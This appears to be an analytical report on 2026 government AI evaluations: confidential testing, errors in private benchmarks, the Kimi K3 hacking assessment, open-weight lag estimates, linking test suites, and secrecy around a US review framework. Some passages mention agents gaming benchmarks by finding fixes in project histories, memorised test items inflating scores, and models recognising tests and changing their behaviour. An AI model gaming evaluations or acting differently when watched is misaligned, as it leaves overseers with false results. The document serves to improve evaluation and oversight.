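| How much of the model's code the tester could see | All of it, including the architecture | Some of it |

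The 2026 pilot went much further, since it protected material that its owners actually wanted to keep secret. But the earlier arrangement was better in one respect, because neither the tester nor the developer owned the cloud or verified the software.

The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. The hardware adds little delay, as NVIDIA engineers estimate that encryption slows it by less than 5%.

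Model size is a bigger obstacle. The Google pilot used one NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such processors just to hold its weights. The processors would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted connections. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that even the timing of these exchanges could reveal something about the model. In their 2026 report, they propose large clusters as the next step.

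Agents would be even harder to test this way. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra spent about 15 hours sending commands to a simulated network and reading the responses. To run such a test blind, UK AISI would have to fit the entire network inside the enclave or connect the enclave to its own machines. The approved list is supposed to prevent hidden code from making such a connection. The two sides could allow a single encrypted link to the tester, but they would have to ensure nothing else could use it, and each tool the agent needed would add to the code they had to inspect.

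A government tester could start with question sets, such as UK AISI's chemistry and biology questions, which need no tools and have the most hazardous contents of all the tasks. The tester would have to arrange the legal terms and review the standard parts of the code well before a new model arrived, or the approvals might use up the few days available.

CAISI has begun to look into these methods. In March it agreed with OpenMined to do joint research on evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement lists national security among the reasons for confidentiality, but its example is measuring how much AI helps people at work. It names no model or developer.

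### Mistakes in hidden tasks

Outsiders can't check UK AISI's chemistry and biology questions for mistakes, and a private suite can contain many, as FrontierMath did. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and at the launch Epoch AI planned further expert review and rewards for finding errors. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

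A month later, Epoch AI released a corrected version. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. People had been quoting scores on the faulty version for a year and a half.

Such errors lower the highest possible score, as they would in UK AISI's questions. If a third of the official answers were wrong, a model that scored 60% would be close to the real limit of 67%.

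Public benchmarks also contain such errors, so secrecy isn't the only cause. OpenAI had most of the original problems and their solutions, yet the errors lasted until 2026, so showing the tasks to one interested company isn't enough. But if the set had been public, any mathematician who disagreed with an answer could have written to Epoch AI.

If a model gives the same wrong answer as a task's official solution, and no natural mistake leads to that answer, the model has probably seen the solution. A tester that finds errors in a private suite should therefore check old transcripts for the same wrong answers before discarding the tasks.

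A double-blind test makes errors harder to challenge. Suppose AVERI's staff misread a prompt and marked a harmless response as dangerous. Google couldn't object, because it couldn't see the prompt or the response. In an ordinary test, a developer that broke its promise not to keep logs could look up both.

Testers can look for errors without giving up secrecy. Epoch AI's review suggests that AI models are now good at finding them, and a tester could run an open-weight model on its own machines so that no task leaves the building. It could also show a small random sample of tasks to independent experts. If 42% of the tasks are faulty, the chance that a sample of ten contains at least one faulty task is

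1 − 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 99.6%

so even a very small sample would have revealed that FrontierMath had a problem, provided the experts recognised the fault. Confirming that a suite is good takes more. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, ten tasks would include a faulty one only 40% of the time, and the experts would need to see 59 to have a 95% chance.

The sample has to be random. A tester that picks the examples itself will naturally choose tasks it is confident about.

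A tester can also publish how it made the tasks. NIST (2026) does this in its specification for the quantum dot test, which gives the number of images, the month in which NIST collected or created them, the scoring formula and the labelling method. An algorithm labelled the images, and four experts independently inspected every image and confirmed its label. An outsider can find possible weaknesses in this method without seeing the images. For example, experts who have already seen the algorithm's label may agree with it too readily. NIST could check for this by asking them to label some images without seeing the algorithm's labels.

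In response to the objection about scrutiny, Bucknall and colleagues propose that an official body could accredit evaluators, or that testers could be open about less sensitive subjects and keep only the national security tests private. Accreditation would help the public recognise a careless evaluator but would do less about mistakes by a careful one. Epoch AI, with its expert authors and reviewers, might well have qualified.

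## Comparing results between institutes and over time

An allied government's institute is better placed than the public to check a private suite, because allies can share tasks that neither would publish. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and agreed that it was far behind the best American models at hacking. Other published estimates look harder to reconcile. They put open-weight models between two and eight months behind closed ones, though much of that spread comes from testers measuring different things.

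### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. It reports results from ExploitBench, the public benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and from The Last Ones, UK AISI's private 32-step company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench percentages.

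| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is a model running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best results for other models were six and seven out of ten. The completions alone are only moderate evidence of a gap, since two equally good models would show a difference at least as large as one versus six about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The average number of steps is more informative, and it ranks the models in the same order as ExploitBench.

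The institutes take joint credit for both tests. But UK AISI built The Last Ones, and CAISI had used ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so each institute probably ran the test it already had. If so, each result in the assessment comes from one institute, and the other did not repeat it.

A second signature still has some value, because CAISI's staff presumably had a chance to question the British result before signing it, and UK AISI's staff the American one. Outsiders can now repeat Kimi K3's ExploitBench run, because both the benchmark and the model are public. They can't repeat the American average, because the institutes did not name the American models and tested them with some safeguards switched off (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

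The joint statement would be more useful if both institutes had run both tests and published both sets of scores. For example, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench on 8 July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint figure 15 days later was 24.4%. If the later figure has the same standard error, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time, so something in the setup or scoring probably changed. A three-point difference doesn't affect the conclusions about Kimi K3, which was eight points ahead of GLM-5.2 and 44 points behind the American average, but it could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models.

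UK AISI and CAISI say they ran only selected tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Without the model's parameters, they presumably had to use someone else's servers, as they do with closed American models. That may be why the assessment includes no results from PortBench or from the British suite of narrow hacking tasks. If so, Moonshot, or whoever ran the model, may also have a log of Kimi K3's one complete attack on The Last Ones.

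### Estimates of the open-weight lag

In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates a gap of four to seven months, but covers only hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May estimate of the gap in general ability, averaged over the best open-weight models since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

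| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
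| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Several | Overall ability | Several | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Not a single model | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | Fable 5.1 | 64 or 93 days |

The lags in the two July rows are simply the time between the models' release dates.

#### Different models and subjects

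The two governments' figures agree when they cover the same model and subject. Both institutes found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, which is a lag of four months. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is for an older Chinese model and also covers mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. By July, CAISI's overall estimate for the best Chinese model implied a six-month lag, though its test suite no longer included the abstract reasoning puzzles.

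Neither CAISI's results nor Epoch AI's settle whether open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. CAISI's July results imply that they are. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, with a lag of four months in general and six to seven months in hacking, but Epoch AI made those two estimates nearly five months apart and on different models.

The estimates also divide the models differently. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI and Epoch AI compare open models with closed ones. This made little difference while the best open-weight models were all Chinese. But in December Amazon released Ergo, a strong American open-weight model, which counts as American in CAISI's comparison and as open in the other two. Raschka estimates that Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release.

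#### Different tasks and budgets

On the narrow tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking even then. DeepSeek's lag on that range must therefore be more than seven months, which exceeds UK AISI's headline figure. UK AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them.

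A developer can find a test on which its model has no lag. Lee and Barry put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Private tests may also show a longer lag than public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. This could be because models have memorised or heavily practised the public tasks, or because the private tests are flawed. Private testers often run Chinese models through other companies to keep their tasks from the developers, and those companies' versions may work less well than the original. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 by running the models itself.

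Budgets are a less likely cause of disagreement. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at a narrow task under its usual token cap, while CAISI counted tokens differently and limited ExploitBench to 300 messages. A tight budget changes the lag between open-weight and closed models only if it limits one group more than the other. When UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and used its whole suite, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

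#### Different definitions of lag

Even with fixed scores, the lag depends on which closed model the tester uses for comparison. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, and the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22. A tester who looks for the closed model with the most similar score will choose Opus 4.6 and report a lag of five months. A tester who looks for the first closed model with a published average at least as high will choose Mythos Preview and report three months. The two-month difference depends on a single step out of 32, which is well within the variation to expect from ten attempts.

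The date from which the tester counts back matters as well. Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 64 days on 4 November, when its parameters became public, and 93 days on 3 December. The model had not become any worse in between. The second figure is the age of the closed model that first reached the same score, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If open-weight models trail by *L* months at release and a new leader arrives every *k* months, the lag on an average day is

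*L* + *k*/2

If the lag is four months at release and a new leader appears every three months, the average lag over time is 5.5 months. Two careful testers could therefore report lags of 4 and 5.5 months from the same data.

A lag of six to seven months can mean very different abilities depending on the date it is counted from. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, around when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Counting back from October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, gives March or April, around when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. UK AISI regards the jump in hacking ability from February's models to April's as one of the largest it has seen. Anyone quoting the figure should therefore give both the model and the starting date.

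A short lag can also accompany a large gap in ability. Kimi K3 was three to five months behind on The Last Ones but stopped more than 11 steps short of the leading American models. The lag measures how long ago closed models were at the same level, and they can get far ahead in a few months if they improve quickly. For this reason, UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the April models.

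### Linking an old suite to a new one

The British claim that the gap has narrowed requires comparable scores from 2025 and 2026. The simplest way to get them is to use only tasks that every model has attempted, as UK AISI did with 70 of its 96 narrow tasks. This needs no statistical model, but it discards 26 tasks. Only eight of the remaining 70 are at expert level, so each of those eight accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert-level score.

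Comparisons also depend on consistent labels. In the same post, UK AISI describes apprentice tasks as requiring roughly one to three years' experience, but elsewhere it has said less than one year. A reader comparing apprentice scores from two publications can't assume that the label covers the same tasks.

When a tester replaces most of its tasks, it can link the old and new suites with anchors, which are models or tasks that stay the same in both. In the IRT model that CAISI uses, an AI model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary and may shift with each new suite.

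Suppose a reference model has an ability of 1.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. The model itself hasn't changed, so the zero point must have moved. The correction is

1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5

and the tester adds it to every score on the new scale. A new model with a score of 0.8 then has

0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3

on the old scale. The new model was 1.3 above the reference model before the correction and still is afterwards, so its odds of solving any given task are *e*^1.3, or about 3.7, times as high. The correction only makes it possible to compare the new model with models that never took the new suite.

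One reference model is a weak link. If its ability has a standard error of 0.15 on each scale, the correction has a standard error of

√(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21

This error shifts every new model by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons among them, but it affects the apparent progress since the old suite. Errors also build up with each refresh. After four refreshes, each with its own link, the standard error is 0.42, and an error of that size would multiply the odds by about 1.5. Using four reference models for every link would halve the standard error, if their errors are independent.

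Using several reference models also lets the tester check the link. If a second model scored 1.6 on the old scale, it should score 0.1 on the new one. If it scores 0.5, its correction would be 1.1 rather than 1.5, and the two suites may be measuring somewhat different skills, which no single correction can fix.

CAISI links its suites by fitting old and new results together. Its July estimates include results from Cybench, CVE-Bench, *Breakpoint* and other benchmarks that it now calls historical. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to compare models tested on only one set. The link is weakest for Kimi K3, whose place on the scale depends entirely on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench.

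#### When anchor tasks leak

Anchor tasks work the same way as reference models. If their average difficulty is 0.4 on the old scale and −1.1 on the new one, the correction is again 1.5. But anchor tasks have to stay in use for years, and each test of a closed model exposes them again.

Suppose the anchor tasks leak and most of the newer models learn them. The tasks then look easier than they are, with an average difficulty of, say, −2.1 on the new scale. The correction rises to 2.5, and the model with a score of 0.8 gets 3.3 instead of 2.3. Its apparent odds of success are 2.7 times what they should be. This happens even to a model that has never seen the anchor tasks, because the tester adds the same correction to every score.

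A tester can spot a leak of one or two anchor tasks because those tasks will have become easier while the others haven't. If all the anchor tasks leaked together, they would still agree with one another, but a link based on an older reference model, trained before the leak, would give a different correction and reveal the problem.

The Last Ones would be a natural anchor for these comparisons because UK AISI has run many models on it, from Opus 4.5 to Kimi K3, but those runs may have left logs with several companies. ExploitBench is riskier because it is public, and memorization may already have inflated GPT-6 Astra's score on it.

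#### When every model solves them

An anchor task that every model solves no longer has a measurable difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds in all 100 attempts at one task. Its true success rate is probably at least 97%, which puts its ability at least 3.5 above the task's difficulty. But a difference of 5 or 10 would fit the results just as well, so the tester can't use the task to calculate a correction.

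A reference model that scores zero or 100% on a test cannot be used to link it to another test, because the score does not show how far the model's ability falls below or above the test's difficulty. Each of the three OpenAI models that UK AISI ran on Zero Energy scored either zero or 100%, so none can be used to link that network to The Last Ones. UK AISI would need a model that succeeds some of the time, or partial credit for intermediate steps.

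#### When the reference model disappears

A company can withdraw a closed model at any time, after which testers can't run it on new tasks. The safest precaution is to run current models on both the old and new test suites as soon as the new one is ready.

Open-weight models are better references in this respect because, as UK AISI notes, providers can't change or withdraw them once they are in use. However, they trail the best closed models. If a suite is hard enough to challenge those models, an open-weight reference may fail every task and so provide no link between results.

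A reference model can also get worse without anyone noticing. If a hosting company compresses it to save memory, and its score on the new scale falls from −0.5 to −0.8, the correction would rise from 1.5 to 1.8 and every new model would look 0.3 better than it is.

### What the international network recommends

The best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026 recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but allows prompts and settings to differ. If the purpose is to measure the most a model can do, each model should get the prompt that suits it best. CAISI did this when it used the developer's own prompt for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests.

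Looking for the best prompt is sensible, but it makes results harder to compare between institutes, because two institutes may put different amounts of effort into it. UK AISI says it did no special tuning for the open-weight models in its comparison, so it probably understated their ability slightly. The network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they chose the final one, which would at least show other institutes how much effort went in.

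The network advises evaluators to number each version of a test, with a new main number for a change of design and a new minor number for a bug fix. It also advises them to keep the full logs of both the model and any AI grader, and to record the model version, the hosting company and the exact version of the test code. If CAISI had published version numbers with its own GLM-5.2 score of 21.4% and the joint score of 24.4%, readers could have seen whether the test had changed.

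Evaluators should compare some of their results with the developer's or other published scores, and investigate large differences, to catch a badly hosted model. CAISI's check on DeepSeek showed that this works best with public benchmarks. A tester that uses only private tasks has no outside score to compare with, which is a good reason to include at least one public test in a private suite.

The guide is less useful for the tests that cause the most trouble. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, so it gives no procedure for linking an old suite to a new one. Both tests of Kimi K3 were agent tests, but the guide leaves out most of what is specific to agents and refers readers to NIST, METR and others for that. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members plan to pay particular attention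 to agents in their next round of guidance.

The institutes could start by measuring how much their results differ for the same model. Each would download the same open-weight model, run it on the same numbered version of a public agent benchmark, and record its score before seeing the others'. They would then repeat the test with the same prompts, agent software and budgets. If the scores ranged over ten points the first time and two the second, most of the disagreement would come from the institutes' choices of prompts, software and budgets. The tests would not expose any private tasks, and readers would learn how large a difference between two institutes' scores has to be before it can be attributed to the models.

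## What outsiders can check when tests and results are withheld

Institutes can compare scores only if they are free to publish them. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. By August the administration had finished a framework for reviewing models before release, and has since refused to publish any of it. These restrictions are much more secretive than the practices of UK AISI or CAISI's own earlier work, and the need to keep test tasks out of training data explains very little of the added secrecy.

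### The pause in CAISI's reports

The framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

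On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies.

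Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the reported halt in CAISI's publishing. In the letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asks the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and praises its public reports on Chinese models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* treats the halt as fact and adds that in May the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

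Yet CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and the joint one of Kimi K3 on 23 July, both before the order's 1 August deadline. The White House may have lifted the pause early or made exceptions. The pause may also have applied only to reviews of American models, since both reports were about Chinese ones. CAISI used American models for comparison and named them in the first report, but the joint report gave only an average for unnamed models. Leaving out the names could be a sign of new limits, though UK AISI might equally have asked for it.

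### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). When asked what it contained, the official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group of companies, but those not invited learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

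The order describes a framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detail on the framework's text, based on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and log who did. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes sense because results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the final version.

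Open models are excluded. Judging by CAISI's July reports, the American government therefore publishes test results for models that anybody can download and test, but not for closed American models. The public has a greater need for results on the closed models, because outsiders can't examine them before release.

### The records request and the lawsuit

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for records about the framework, and on 1 September it sued. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for getting access to models, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It asks the court to set a deadline of 30 September for the records and for an index justifying anything the agencies withhold. It argues that the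 information will soon be out of date because new models are going through the review every few weeks.

In mid-September, the White House's science office sent the first reply, 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but on 30 October the government still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

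The fullest account of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small outlet that read the government's letter and index. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
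| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security, and the letter warns of "grave damage" if the records were released. The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government says it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal discussion before a decision.

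The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified records. Somebody may have classified the framework after 3 August, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Reviewing a classified text with company employees would also be odd, unless they all had security clearances or saw a different version.

The index also shows that officials were clearing trusted partners for particular models five weeks before the framework was finished. This fits the complaint, which says that a Commerce Department directive on 12 June led to the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, and that trusted partners were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. A company that has seen this happen may feel pressure to join the framework, even though it is described as "voluntary".

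As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge can read withheld records in private before ruling, so at least one outsider may eventually see the seven pages.

### Five things a tester can keep secret

A seven-page framework can't contain many test tasks, so the government must have other reasons for hiding it. A tester can withhold its tasks, its method, the pass mark, the results or the terms of its access to models. The American government has withheld nearly all of these.

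| What the tester can withhold | American framework | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Classified | Mostly private |
| Method | Classified | Largely public |
| Pass mark | Classified, according to Axios | None, as it does not decide which models companies release |
| Results | Unpublished, apart from reports on Chinese models | Many published, some without the models' names |
| Terms of access | Withheld, with some details in the press | Mostly unpublished |

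#### Tasks

Contamination is a reason to keep the tasks and their answers private, and for hacking tests security is another. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of attacks could help malicious people evaluate or improve their own systems. Protect Democracy doesn't dispute this, since it left the benchmarks out of its request.

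#### Method

Publishing that a suite has 95 tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt doesn't give a model any answers to memorise. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect that ability.

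Truong and colleagues give the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as one example. The College Board keeps current questions confidential, but it publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' college grades. Anyone can therefore dispute whether the SAT measures what it should without seeing the current questions. They think the content of AI tests needs even stricter secrecy, because students forget most questions while a company's server can log all of them.

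For a hacking benchmark, the equivalent of college grades would be evidence that models with high scores are better at breaking into real networks. An agency could publish that evidence without the tasks. The agency might object that publishing its method would reveal which attacks it fears most, or which real network it had copied. That could justify hiding the layout of a simulated network, which is part of the test's content rather than its method, but not the number of tasks, the token budget or the way the agency checks its graders.

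#### Pass mark

The case for keeping scoring thresholds private is stronger than it looks. Truong and colleagues favor doing so, and they cite economic models in which hiding part of a scoring rule discourages gaming. In one model, by Ederer and colleagues, an employer doesn't reveal how it will weight two measures of performance.

Suppose a test covers two skills, the tester wants developers to work on both, and a developer has ten units of effort to divide between them. If the developer knows that the first skill counts for 80% of the score, it will put all ten units there and score 8. If it knows only that the weights are equally likely to be 80/20 or 20/80, putting everything into one skill gives a score of 8 or 2, while splitting the effort evenly gives 5 for certain. The average is 5 either way, so a developer who dislikes risk will work on both skills.

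But the employer in that model announces both sets of weights it may use and hides only which one it chooses. The model therefore supports making the method public and keeping one number in it secret.

A secret threshold is also easiest to work out for the companies most able to game it. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, and each answer reveals something about the threshold. If a developer could choose which versions to ask about, five answers would narrow a 100-point range to about three points. No company will be able to ask that freely, but a large one that submits several models a year will learn a good deal. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry are left guessing.

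The order doesn't specify what should determine the threshold or how much of it officials should publish. IAPS, a policy institute, noticed this gap at once. Without access to the threshold and scores, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two equally capable models alike. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that this administration shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt because it has retaliated against AI companies before. Allen argues the case against the administration, but a fair administration would also benefit from being able to prove its fairness.

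#### Results

A developer cannot learn the questions from a score of 73%, so contamination is no reason to hide the score. A government could argue that criminals would use published scores to choose a model. That is a serious concern while a model is unreleased, or while companies are still fixing software flaws it has found. The concern is much weaker once the model is on sale and its developer is advertising its hacking scores, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, so delaying publication would usually be enough.

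Test results can be useful to outsiders even if the method stays secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker kept the method secret, but the news organisation ProPublica showed that the program was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk as white defendants. If governments published models' test scores, researchers could compare them with how the models later perform in real attacks. Rost also warns that disclosure stops helping when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, because the published results are then wrong.

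#### Terms of access

The names of trusted partners, the criteria for choosing them, the companies' duties under the framework and the framework's legal basis contain no test material. The government has promised to keep customer lists confidential, and it has another plausible reason to withhold the partners' names, because anyone hoping to steal an unreleased model could use them to find out which companies have it. But the promise doesn't cover the criteria, the duties or the legal basis, since none of them is a customer list.

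The government's critics have mostly asked for less than full publication. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold some portions, but calls for publishing the standards, requirements and structure. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for the administration's policy on access to models and suggests an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The government could likewise have answered the records request by blacking out the names and releasing the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that it couldn't separate out anything releasable.

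Secrecy about the terms also makes it harder for companies to decide whether to join. Before the August meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company that had not been briefed might have to choose without knowing the rules.

### The British comparison

A government can keep its tasks private and still publish a good deal about its tests. UK AISI, for example, has published a technical report on Zero Energy. It has also made Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, free for anyone to use. CAISI recommends a feature of Inspect to testers who want to control which websites an agent can reach.

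Outsiders can find bugs in open evaluation software even when the test questions are private. If Inspect handled a model's tool calls badly, a programmer could discover this by running a public benchmark, and the fix would also improve the private tests. But access to the software wouldn't help anyone find a wrong answer in the private chemistry questions.

The NSA is an intelligence agency and more secretive than a science department, but this is a weak explanation for the difference. The NCSC, which is part of the NSA's British counterpart, GCHQ, reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and UK AISI still published its report. A better justification for the American secrecy is that the US framework affects who gets a model and when, while UK AISI only gives advice. Companies may share less with an agency that publishes everything they agree to. But a body that influences releases also needs more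 outside scrutiny than one that writes reports.

UK AISI is not especially open about its dealings with companies. For example, readers of the Zero Energy report can't tell whether OpenAI agreed to delete its logs of the 12 successful attacks.

### Ways to recover some scrutiny

A tester that is allowed to publish anything can let outsiders check a test in several ways while keeping most of the tasks private. The table includes STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models.

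| Remedy | Errors it would catch | What it would leak | Use by state testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts for a representative subset | Faulty setups, cheating, unfair scoring | The tasks in the subset | CAISI recommends it but has not done it for PortBench |
| Releasing retired tasks | Wrong answers, unclear or irrelevant questions | The old tasks and their style | No regular practice known |
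| Cleared outside experts | The same, including in hazardous tasks | Little, if the experts are careful | UK AISI, mainly while building tests |
| Fingerprint published before testing | Tasks swapped or dropped after the results | Almost nothing | None known |
| Reporting standard such as STREAM | Missing sample sizes, budgets and baselines | Very little | Partly, through the international network's own guide |

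#### Transcripts

CAISI's advice comes from experience. The public coding benchmark SWE-bench publishes the logs of models on its leaderboard. When people discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's history, they could check the old logs to see how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI also learned from published transcripts that other testers were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's instructions were unclear about which was right.

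Publishing a transcript reveals the task. If a tester published transcripts for a tenth of its remaining private tasks with every new model, less than half of the suite would still be private after seven models (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%). The tester would reveal fewer tasks by choosing one subset at the start and publishing transcripts of every model on those same tasks. Later models might have trained on them, which would spoil the scores on the subset, but a badly configured agent program would still be visible in the transcripts.

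CAISI suggests that testers who can't share any transcripts should at least describe their settings and how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating. Outsiders can then question those methods, although they have to trust that the description is accurate.

#### Retired tasks

If a tester released its retired tasks, outsiders could find the kind of errors that went unnoticed in FrontierMath. They would find them late, perhaps after a government had acted on the scores, but they could still correct the record and judge how careful the tester had been.

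Most retired coding tasks are not hazardous and are no longer used as anchors, so a tester could release them. But NIST often keeps its face recognition data secret after an evaluation ends, according to Truong and colleagues.

#### Outside experts

For hazardous tasks, the best option is to let a few people with security clearances read them and publish an assessment. UK AISI has used outside specialists from Deloitte, SpecterOps and the NCSC, but mainly to design or build its tests. People who helped write a question aren't the best judges of it, and none of these specialists has published an assessment.

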